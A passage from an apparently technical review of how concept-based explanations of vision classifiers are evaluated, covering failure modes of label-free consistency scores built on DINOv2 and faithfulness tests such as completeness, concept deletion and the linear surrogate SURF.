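Two words that each occur in 1 percent of passages and together in 0.1 percent score 2.30/6.91 = 0.33. A pair scores 0 if the words occur together no more often than chance predicts, and 1 if they never occur apart. The calculation has the same structure as semantic coherence but uses word association instead of visual similarity.

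Earlier studies had found that such scores agreed with people's ratings of topics from classical models. Researchers then used the scores as evidence that newer neural models were better. Hoyle and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, checked whether people agreed. They compared one classical and two neural models on two collections of text. People rated the topics and tried to spot an unrelated word inserted into each one, which is easier when the other words clearly belong together. One model sometimes came out ahead on the automatic scores when people's judgements showed no clear winner.

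Later results were more mixed. Lim and Lauw (2023), in *Large-Scale Correlation Analysis of Automated Metrics for Topic Models*, found some correlation between automatic scores and human judgement, especially for general collections of text. Stammbach and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, had language models judge the topics, and these judgements correlated more strongly with people's than the older scores did. Hoyle also co-authored the second paper.

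The C²-score could have the same problem. It was compared with human judgement only on late-layer concepts from one type of network, but researchers have since used it to rank CFM. The risk would be greater for DisParQ, because its concepts and the score both rely on DINOv2. Its concepts may score well because they match distinctions in DINOv2's features, including some that people do not notice or care about. A small set of new human ratings for each new type of model would show whether the score still ranks concepts as people do.

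## When does a label-free score give the wrong answer?

A label-free score can rank most concepts as people do and still be wrong about some kinds. Many of these errors come from the evaluator model, which may produce nearly the same features for things a person would distinguish.

### Left and right, front and rear

Researchers test features like DINOv2's by matching points between photographs. A program takes a marked point in one photograph, such as a cat's left front paw, and finds the most similar features in another. In *Telling Left from Right*, Zhang, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) counted a match as correct if it was within a tenth of the object's longer side from the true match. DINOv2 matched 53.9 percent of points correctly, but only 42.0 percent when the second photograph also showed a similar part, such as another paw. They also tested whether DINOv2's features could show which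 way a cat was facing, by comparing them with those of template pictures. The features distinguished front from back every time, but left from right in only 63.8 percent of cases.

*When Position Favors the Wrong Part* (Wang, 2026) made the task easier by offering only two candidates, such as the left and right eye of the second animal, so guessing would be right half the time. Wang also looked separately at cases where position is misleading. For example, if one cat faces left and the other right, the matching eye may be on the opposite side of the head in the photograph. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

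| Model | All cases | Position favours the wrong part |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 58.6 | 33.6 |
| DINOv3 | 64.9 | 36.1 |
| CLIP | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.7 | 49.9 |
| MARCO | 91.4 | 84.6 |

DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, does only slightly better. Both models do worse than chance when position is misleading, so their features partly reflect where a part lies on the object rather than which part it is.

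Wang's measurements also indicate how little a consistency score would drop for a concept that mixes left and right wings. For each point, Wang calculated how much of the feature vector changes when the photograph is mirrored. If *F* is the vector in the original and *F*′ the vector at the same point in the mirrored copy, both of length 1, the changing share is

(1 − *F* · *F*′) / 2

For DINOv2, the median share was 4.8 percent, which gives a cosine similarity of 1 − 2 × 0.048 = 0.90. A mirrored left wing looks like a right wing, so the left and right wings can have a similarity of about 0.90 even though they are different parts.

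Suppose a concept highlights left wings in half of its photographs and right wings in the other half. If wings on the same side have a similarity of 1 and wings on opposite sides have a similarity of 0.90, the concept's coherence is about 0.95, compared with 1 for a concept that highlights only left wings. Centring would increase this difference a little. If the shared offset accounts for 0.3 of the similarity, removing it lowers the similarity between opposite sides to 0.86 and the coherence to 0.93. Differences between species, lighting and pose would easily hide a gap of this size.

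A high score is right if people read the concept as "wing" and wrong if they read it as "left wing". The part-consistency score of Huang and colleagues can be wrong in the opposite way. A prototype that finds the visible wing every time could still fail, because CUB marks the two wings separately and a bird seen from the side usually shows only one.

Other repeated parts cause the same difficulty. According to *Geometry Matters* (2026), wheels, legs and windows can have nearly identical features, but descriptors from a 3D shape model can separate a front wheel from a rear one.

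Some possible remedies reintroduce labels. Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy on the difficult points to 77.4 percent by adding a small network on top of existing features. They trained it on points that people had marked, so a score that used it would no longer be fully label-free. Adding features from the image generator Stable Diffusion requires no part labels. It raised accuracy to 98.6 percent on the cats' left-right direction, but only to 49.3 percent on the difficult points.

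MARCO adapts DINOv2 for matching, and most of its advantage comes from a trained network that enlarges the feature grid. In the misleading cases, Wang measured 36 percent before this step and 85 percent after it. Ordinary enlargement made no difference. The C²-score and semantic coherence also enlarge DINOv2's grid with trained networks (LoftUp and AnyUp). Running Wang's test on those enlarged features would show whether they have the same weakness.

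### Position in the photograph

Features can also look alike because they come from the same place in two photographs. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) found that DINOv3 features from the left side of one image tended to match features from the left side of another, whatever the images showed. This happened mostly in areas with little content, such as plain backgrounds. With DINOv3 as the evaluator, a concept that highlights a white wall in one photograph, sky in the next and snow in a third could therefore look consistent if all three are in the top left corner.

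Subtracting the dataset's mean vector does not solve this problem, because it removes the same vector at every position. Cuttano and colleagues instead pass an image of random noise through the model. The noise contains no objects, so the main directions in which its features vary must come mostly from position. Removing those directions from the features of real photographs improved point matching by up to 6.6 percentage points.

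They found that the effect was much weaker in DINOv2, which current label-free scores use. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for concern, because its tests, also with noise images, found strong spatial patterns in both models. In the base version of DINOv2, 8 percent of the directions carried these patterns, and on real photographs those directions accounted for 53 percent of the variation between patches.

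The two results are compatible, because Lin and colleagues mainly examined the keys, internal vectors that determine which patches the last layer combines, while the consistency scores use the model's output features. Wang also shifted objects sideways by up to a fifth of the frame, which hardly changed how well the mirror-sensitive component of DINOv2's features separated left from right. Position in the frame is therefore probably a smaller problem for DINOv2-based scores than position on the object. Computing the scores with and without the noise correction would settle the question and take little work.

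### Colours, curves and edges

Simple early-layer concepts may instead score too low. For example, DINOv2 might represent a yellow bus and a yellow flower so differently that a perfectly consistent concept for yellow gets a low score.

DINOv2's features appear to carry colour information. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained simple classifiers to read colour from the averaged patch features of five models, including DINOv2, and found that colour became harder to read when visible colour was removed from the images. But a trained classifier can pick out the few directions that carry colour and ignore the rest, while cosine similarity uses every direction.

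Suppose colour accounts for 5 percent of a vector's squared length and the kind of object for the other 95 percent. Two buses of unrelated colours then have a similarity of 0.95, while a yellow bus and a yellow flower have a similarity of 0.05. Yet a classifier could identify the colour from the same vectors without error.

Evidence about which images have similar features is therefore more relevant. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) labelled 900 images by three simple visual properties and checked how often an image's nearest neighbours shared them. DINOv2 remained strongly sensitive to these properties until its late layers. In one example, an image's nearest neighbours in DINOv2 all showed outdoor backgrounds, mostly green grass of similar texture, while those in another network also included logs and wooden floorboards. This suggests that colour and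 texture affect which images have similar features in DINOv2. But the comparison used whole images, so it does not show that a small yellow region would count as similar across unrelated objects.

Thin patterns have another disadvantage. Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined 26,459 patches on objects with labelled parts in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, and found that about 22 percent contained more than one part. The closer a patch was to a boundary between parts, the less clearly its features belonged to either part. A concept for a curved outline lies almost entirely on such boundaries, so its pooled vector partly describes whatever is on both sides.

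The researchers address this by finding boundaries from contrast in the image itself and averaging the features within each resulting region. On CUB, this brought automatically discovered parts closer to the labelled ones. It would help a score with small parts such as beaks, but not with outlines, because outlines are themselves boundaries.

A calibration test would be more useful for simple patterns. One could paint the same yellow patch or the same curve onto many unrelated photographs, restrict the attribution maps to the painted area and compute the score. If these artificial concepts score low, then low scores for real colour and curve concepts are weak evidence that those concepts are inconsistent.

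### Concepts and evaluators with shared ancestry

An evaluator may also give higher scores to concepts learned from features like its own, because both sets of features may group certain textures together for no reason a person would recognise. CFM could easily benefit from this, because it smooths its features with DINO.

Alshami and colleagues recomputed VPS, the share of concepts whose regions split into visual clusters, with two other models to test how much the score depends on the evaluator. The models were OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on two billion public image-caption pairs, and the original DINO.

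With both replacements, CFM and MSAE still had the lowest shares of polysemantic concepts on CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part at the two lowest thresholds, 0.05 and 0.10. At higher thresholds, the differences between models mostly shrank and some ranks changed, especially on CUB. The lead of CFM and MSAE therefore does not depend on DINOv2 alone, but the exact order of the models varies with the evaluator and the threshold.

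Both replacements are somewhat related to the models under test. The original DINO is even closer to CFM's smoothing step than DINOv2 is, and OpenCLIP was trained with the same method as the CLIP features behind MSAE. CFM's lead under OpenCLIP and MSAE's lead under DINO are therefore the more convincing results, although CFM also builds partly on CLIP. DN-CBM uses CLIP features too but did not share MSAE's lead under OpenCLIP, so related features are evidently not enough for a good score.

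Alshami and colleagues changed the evaluator only for VPS, not for semantic coherence. Their result may not hold for coherence, because two evaluators could produce the same groups but differ on which of two ungrouped concepts is more uniform. Recomputing coherence and the C²-score with a model trained differently, for example by reconstructing hidden pixels, would test whether these scores depend on the evaluator.

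Agreement between evaluators cannot reveal an error they all make. In Wang's test, CLIP and ResNet-50 were no better than DINOv2 at separating left from right across all cases, so a concept that mixes left and right wings could pass under all three models.

### A "dog ear" map that covers the whole dog

Even with a perfect evaluator, the score can be misleading if the attribution maps are too broad. For example, a bottleneck model might have a concept named "dog ear" whose map spreads evenly over the whole dog in every photograph.

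Suppose a dog has ten parts of equal size, and the ears are one of them. The feature vector of each part is the sum of three components, each of length 1 and perpendicular to all the others:

- a "dog" component, the same for every part in every photograph
- a part component, the same for that part in every photograph
- an individual component, different for every part in every photograph, which reflects things like breed and lighting

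A map that covers only the ears gives a vector with a squared length of 3. The ear vectors of two photographs share their first two components, so their similarity is 2/3 ≈ 0.67.

A map that covers the whole dog averages the ten parts. The dog component keeps its full length. The ten part components point in different directions, so their average has a squared length of only 1/10, and the same is true of the ten individual components. The similarity between two photographs is

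(1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.92

The incorrect map, which covers the whole dog, thus scores 0.92, and the correct map, which covers only the ears, scores 0.67. Averaging over a large area removes the details that make two ears look different. EPG, which uses labels, ranks the maps correctly, giving 0.1 to the whole dog and 1 to the ears.

Real features also seem to contain something like the dog component. When Cuttano and colleagues searched a new photograph for features similar to those of a person's head, the response often covered the whole person.

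The C²-score subtracts the same random baseline from both maps' scores, so the broad map stays 0.25 ahead of the correct one. If the concept belongs to a single class, subtracting the average within-class baseline of about 0.40 leaves 0.52 for the broad map and 0.27 for the correct one. In a shared dictionary, the baseline is close to zero and the scores hardly change.

Restricting the random maps to the dog would make things worse. Such maps would score about 0.92, so the broad map would end up at 0 and the correct ear map at −0.25. A better baseline is the similarity between the concept's region in one photograph and the whole dog in another. In the example, this similarity is 0.58 for the ear map and 0.92 for the broad map. Subtracting it from each map's score gives 0.09 for the ear map and 0 for the broad map, which is the right order. This correction needs an outline of the dog, which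 a segmentation program could supply, but it doesn't need labelled parts.

A simpler safeguard is to report how large the maps are. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues count the pixels needed to cover 80 percent of a concept's positive attribution. If a concept is named "dog ear", a count close to the size of the whole dog would be a clear warning. But a large map is not necessarily a fault when a discovered concept has no name, since the concept may be "dog" or "fur".

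### Meanings that appear only at weaker activations

The C²-score and VPS use the images in which a concept is strongest, so both can miss a second meaning that occurs mainly in images where the concept is weaker.

Suppose a concept is active in 1,000 photographs. The strongest 50, with an average activation of 10, all show wheels. The other 950 have an average activation of 2, and 350 of them show plates. The C²-score uses only the strongest 5 percent, so it covers only wheels. Someone who read the concept as "wheel" would be wrong in 35 percent of the photographs where it is active. The plates also supply 700 of the total activation of 2,400, or 29 percent, which is too much to dismiss even though each response to a plate is weak.

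The problem is likely to be greatest for concepts that are active almost everywhere. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues sometimes trained dictionaries with concepts active on more than 60 percent of feature vectors, and they preferred dictionaries with fewer such concepts. In an early layer of one finished network, a small set of concepts still contributed to every decision, and removing only a few concepts sharply reduced accuracy. If a concept is active in all 50,000 test images, the C²-score covers 2,500 of them, and the other 47,500 may show the same thing more faintly or something else.

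Results for PIP-Net and D-CBM differed across selections of images, but this is only weak evidence that a concept's meaning changes with its strength. Other settings also differed in those comparisons, so they do not show how often such changes occur.

Sampling across the whole range would measure this directly. One could sort a concept's active images by strength, divide them into ten bands and draw the same number from each. One would then need to measure how similar each band's regions are to one another and to those in the strongest band. The comparison with the strongest band is necessary because a weak band that contained only plates would be perfectly consistent by itself. For the concept above, similarity to the strongest band would drop as soon as plates appeared.

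A concept that scores high on its strongest images but low across all its images is worth checking. Blurred maps or half-hidden objects may explain some of the gap, so a person would still have to inspect images from the lower bands.

### What would happen if methods were trained to raise the score?

The errors described so far can occur even when nobody is aiming for a high score. What follows is a prediction about future methods, not an observed result.

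A developer could add the C²-score or semantic coherence to a model's training objective, because small changes to an attribution map produce small, calculable changes in the pooled vector. Training would then favour any change that raised the score, whether or not the concepts became clearer. The model could raise its score by producing broader maps, as in the dog example, or by highlighting places or textures that the evaluator treats as similar but people do not.

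The rules for including concepts make the score even easier to inflate. The C²-score leaves out concepts that are active in fewer than five images. Suppose a dictionary has 600 concepts that score 0.5 and 400 that score 0.1, for a mean of 0.34. If training suppressed the weak concepts until each was active in only four images, the mean would rise to 0.5 even though the other 600 had not improved.

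Training could also fill the dictionary with copies of a few good concepts. Alshami and colleagues have a separate check for duplicates, called dictionary disentanglement. For each concept's vector in the dictionary, it averages the cosine similarity to all other vectors, counting negative values as zero, and subtracts the result from 1. Because of this averaging, small groups of copies barely change the score. If 8,192 concepts formed 4,096 identical pairs, with each pair perpendicular to all the others, the score would be 1 − 1/8,191, or about 0.9999. With groups of about 100 identical concepts instead of pairs, it would still be about 0.99. Reporting each concept's similarity to its closest neighbour would reveal the copies.

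Choosing the best-scoring model from many training runs is a milder form of the same optimisation. It can select runs that happen to exploit the evaluator, though it cannot create new ways to do so. The risk grows with the number of runs and with how much map size, dictionary size and sparsity are allowed to vary.

The usual protection is to hold back part of the test during development. A developer could train with DINOv2, then report results from an unrelated evaluator on new images, along with map sizes, the number of excluded concepts and the model's accuracy. If the score rose under DINOv2 but not under the second evaluator, the training probably exploited quirks of DINOv2. Broad maps would raise the score under both evaluators, so a small set of human ratings would still be needed.

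## Does a consistent concept show what the model uses?

Suppose the last layer of a classifier receives three numbers for each photograph, which measure windows, yellow and wheels. It computes the score for "bus" as

bus = 2 × windows + 1 × yellow + 0 × wheels

The wheel concept has a weight of 0, so it has no effect on the decision, however consistent it is. Neither the part-consistency score nor the C²-score depends on this weight, so both would be the same if it were 10.

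Unused concepts are most likely in a classifier built on general-purpose features. CLIP's features, for example, contain information about many things a bird classifier doesn't need. To find out whether a model uses a concept, one has to examine the step from the concept to the output, and several tests do this without part labels.

### Recovering the prediction from the concepts

The completeness score, which Yeh and colleagues describe, measures how much of a model's accuracy remains when its prediction has to come from the concepts alone. Let *v*(*x*) be the list of concept strengths for image *x*. A function *g* turns this list back into activations, and *h*, the rest of the network, turns the activations into a prediction. If *f* is the whole network, *y* the correct class and *r* the accuracy of random guessing,

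completeness = (max over *g* of P[*h*(*g*(*v*(*x*))) = *y*] − *r*) / (P[*f*(*x*) = *y*] − *r*)

For a model with ten equally common classes and 90 percent accuracy, concepts that allow 74 percent accuracy have a completeness of (0.74 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.8. In practice, *g* is a trained neural network.

Completeness is measured for a set of concepts, and it can't always be divided among them. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs whether an odd number of its *m* on-off features are on. All *m* features together have a completeness of 1. If any one is removed, the rest predict the output no better than guessing, so completeness drops to 0.

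A high score doesn't prove that the model uses the concepts, however. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, worked out the simplest case, with one yes-or-no concept *c* and a classifier *h* that answers +1 or −1. They showed that the best accuracy *g* can achieve in reproducing the classifier's answers is

½ + ½ Σ |E[*h* | *c*]| P(*c*)

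where the sum runs over the two values of *c*. The formula depends only on how often the concept and the answer occur together.

Suppose half of all photographs contain wheels, and the classifier answers "bus" for 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. The average answer is then 0.8 with wheels and −0.8 without, so the best accuracy in predicting the answer from wheels alone is 0.9. Guessing would give 0.5, so the unused wheel concept has a completeness of (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, although its weight is 0. Wheels predict the answer because buses have both wheels and windows.

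Gradients avoid this mistake, at least in a linear layer. TCAV uses them to measure how the class score changes when the activations move slightly in the direction of a concept. In the example, a small move in the wheel direction doesn't change the class score, so the gradient in that direction is 0.

### Deleting and inserting concepts

A more direct test is to remove a concept and see how the model's score changes. If windows, yellow and wheels all have a strength of 1, the bus score is 3. Setting wheels to 0 leaves the score at 3, while setting windows to 0 lowers it to 1.

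Alshami and colleagues apply this idea to bottleneck models. They define a concept's utility as the average absolute change in the correct class's score when the concept is set to 0, and rank the concepts separately for each class. A deletion curve shows how accuracy falls as they remove concepts from the most useful to the least. An insertion curve shows accuracy as they start with every concept at 0 and restore them in the same order. A model that relies on a few concepts has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

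The deletion area also depends on the model's starting accuracy, so a smaller area doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies on fewer concepts. On PartImageNet, the hard model SCBM-A has a deletion area of 0.010 and the ordinary CBM has 0.062, but SCBM-A starts at 10 percent accuracy and the CBM at 71 percent. Dividing each area by the starting accuracy gives 0.10 for SCBM-A and 0.09 for the CBM, which removes most of the difference.

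For models that discover their own concepts, Alshami and colleagues published the curves without the areas under them. Accuracy mostly dropped sharply after they deleted a few concepts. The main exception was CFM, whose accuracy fell more slowly on CUB and PartImageNet. On Pascal-Part, several models kept some accuracy even after extensive deletion. The researchers attribute this remaining accuracy to terms outside the concepts, such as constants in the classifier that favor certain classes.

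They conclude that CFM spreads its evidence over more concepts. CFM activates far fewer concepts per image than MSAE or DN-CBM, so the number of active concepts doesn't explain this, but ranking concepts by class might. CFM uses 6,545 concepts across the CUB test images, but the average image activates only 95 of them, or about 1.5 percent, whereas it activates about half of DN-CBM's. Two photographs of the same species may therefore activate largely different CFM concepts, in which case deleting the top concepts for the species would leave many photographs unaffected. Ranking concepts separately for each image would show whether CFM's evidence is spread out within images or only between them.

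In either case, the curves don't follow the consistency scores. CFM scored best on VPS and its accuracy declined slowly, but MSAE scored best on coherence and its accuracy declined quickly.

In FaCT, each class score is an exact sum of concept contributions, so every concept with a nonzero contribution enters the calculation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used deletion to test whether these contributions identify the most influential concepts better than two approximate measures, saliency (based on gradients) and Sobol indices (based on many random combinations of deleted concepts). Each measure ranked the same set of concepts, on eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes.

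Deleting concepts in order of FaCT's contributions lowered both the top class score and the accuracy fastest, especially in early layers. The comparison with Sobol indices may be a little unfair, because the dictionary was so large that the researchers had to use 4 sampling designs, while CRAFT uses 32. Even 4 designs took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

Much of the drop in the early layers came from the few concepts that contribute to every decision. The researchers suspect these represent the average feature vector. When they excluded these concepts from deletion, the sudden drop disappeared, but FaCT's contributions still gave the best ranking. The model probably needs these concepts, but they would probably score poorly on consistency because a concept that is active everywhere is unlikely to have a clear visual meaning.

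### Why these tests can overstate faithfulness

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) argues that both kinds of test have made concept-based explanations look more faithful than they are.

Their first objection to deletion is that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Setting it to 0 may leave traces of it behind or disturb other concepts. They also point out that deletion can produce activations that no real image would cause, and we may learn little about a network's normal behaviour from how it responds to them. For example, some of FaCT's concepts are always active, so the later layers never receive activations without them. If these concepts are deleted, accuracy might collapse because the input is abnormal, and a method that ranks disruptive concepts first would then look faithful.

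This objection is weaker when the concepts feed directly into a linear classifier, as they do in many bottleneck models. Removing a concept there subtracts its weight times its strength from the class score and changes nothing else. The objection matters most in early layers, where many nonlinear steps follow.

Completeness avoids deletion but needs a surrogate, a procedure that computes the model's output from the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja argue that the surrogate should be as simple as the reasoning we expect from a reader of the explanation. ConceptSHAP, the method that introduced the completeness score, trains a surrogate with about a million parameters, which can extract a prediction from concepts in ways no reader could follow. ICE, a method that factorises activations much as CRAFT does, uses a surrogate that rebuilds the activations and passes them through the model's own last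 layer.

Neither surrogate uses the importance values the explanation gives each concept. An explanation could assign the wheel an importance of 2 instead of 0 without changing its faithfulness score. Both evaluations also focus on the predicted or correct class and ignore errors in the other classes' scores.

### A linear surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), simply multiplies each concept's strength by its stated importance and adds up the results. If *p*ᵢₖ is the strength of concept *k* for class *i*, and αᵢₖ is its importance, the predicted class score is

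*ŷ*ᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ *p*ᵢₖ

This has the same form as the last layer of an ordinary classifier, which computes the score of class *i* as the dot product of the activations with a weight vector, plus a constant. If we treat the vector's direction as a concept and its length as the concept's importance, the model itself counts as a perfect explanation.

SURF measures two errors. The first is the absolute difference between the model's class scores and the surrogate's, averaged over all classes. The second converts both sets of scores into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives a value between 0 and 1. If the model assigns 0.7 to bus, 0.2 to truck and 0.1 to car, and the surrogate assigns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the error is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. The two measures complement each other because the second hides errors among unlikely classes and the first gives the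 predicted class no special weight.

To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. The perfect explanation came from its last layer. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and then the concepts too. A sound measure should give a larger error at each step. The table shows the error in probabilities, averaged over ten runs.

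| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's surrogate | ICE's surrogate | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.862 |
| Random importances and concepts | 0.125 | 0.882 | 0.883 |

Only SURF passes this check. ICE's surrogate doesn't detect the random importances, and ConceptSHAP's surrogate gives a completely random explanation the best score of the three. The ConceptSHAP result depends on its surrogate's training objective, since a second version with a different objective had an error of 0.883 for both the perfect and the fully random explanation. SURF has an advantage because the perfect explanation has exactly the form it assumes. The check shows that SURF responds to random concepts and importances, which is a minimum requirement.

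Agreement on the top class is a weak test. With the random importances, SURF's surrogate still chose the same class as the model for 97.5 percent of images, even though its probabilities were almost entirely wrong.

### Which methods fall?

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods, with five concepts per class, on the same network.

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the model, in percent |
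|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2 |

CRAFT and ConceptSHAP have about the same error as the fully random explanation, and CDISCO's error is larger. MCD does better partly because each of its concepts covers several directions in the activations instead of one. HU-MCD adds a segmentation program to find clearer concepts. The sparse autoencoder also had the smallest error in probabilities on two other networks, but its error on one of them, a VGG11, was 0.567. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

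Using more concepts doesn't reliably help. As the number of concepts grew, CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved little or got worse on at least one of the two errors, while MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts, although it had generally done better in a deletion test in its original paper.

CRAFT's concepts each belong to a single class, so they describe images of other classes badly. SURF counts those errors, which contributes to CRAFT's poor result. Counting them is reasonable if someone wants to know why the model chose "bus" over "truck", but harsh if they only want to know what it recognised in the bus.

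The methods also define importance differently. CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in a score each concept accounts for. These indices were not intended as weights, so the surrogate's scores could have the wrong scale even if CRAFT ranks the concepts correctly. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja calculated importances from the last layer's weights, which suits SURF much better. Rescaling each method's importances before the comparison would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

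SURF can also miss mistakes when two concepts always occur together. If windows and wheels had equal strengths in every test image, an explanation that gave the wheels a weight of 2 and the windows a weight of 0 would reproduce every bus score exactly. Deleting the wheels would expose the mistake but create an unnatural input. The two tests therefore complement each other in the last layer, but SURF doesn't apply to earlier layers, where the path from concept to output isn't linear.

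### Concepts in untrained networks

A concept can affect a model's output without being something the model has learned. One way to check is to look for concepts in a network whose weights are still random. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to trained and random language models, and found that automatic interpretability scores did not distinguish the trained models from the random ones.

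Something similar could happen with images. A network with random weights still responds similarly to patches with similar pixels. A sparse autoencoder trained on its activations might therefore find concepts for blue sky, grass or vertical edges, because those patterns recur in the photographs. DINOv2 would rate the highlighted regions as similar, and the C²-score could be high. The score's random baseline would not correct for this, because it replaces the attribution maps and does not use the network.

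A high score in an untrained network would mean that consistency is weak evidence of learning. The concepts would still be consistent, and someone could still use them to describe the images. But the consistency would come from the photographs and the autoencoder, not from anything the classifier had learned about buses or birds.

The useful quantity would be the difference in score between the trained network and a randomly initialised one. FaCT's concepts in the last block of ResNet-50 score 0.37. If the same procedure on a randomly initialised ResNet-50 gave 0.30, training would account for only 0.07 of the 0.37. The difference would probably vary by concept, since random filters can respond to yellow but are unlikely to detect the eyes of many different animals.

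Tests of faithfulness can't replace this comparison, because an explanation could be faithful to a network that has learned nothing. An untrained network also computes its outputs from its activations, so deleting a "blue sky" concept could change its prediction, and an explanation could reproduce the network's scores perfectly.
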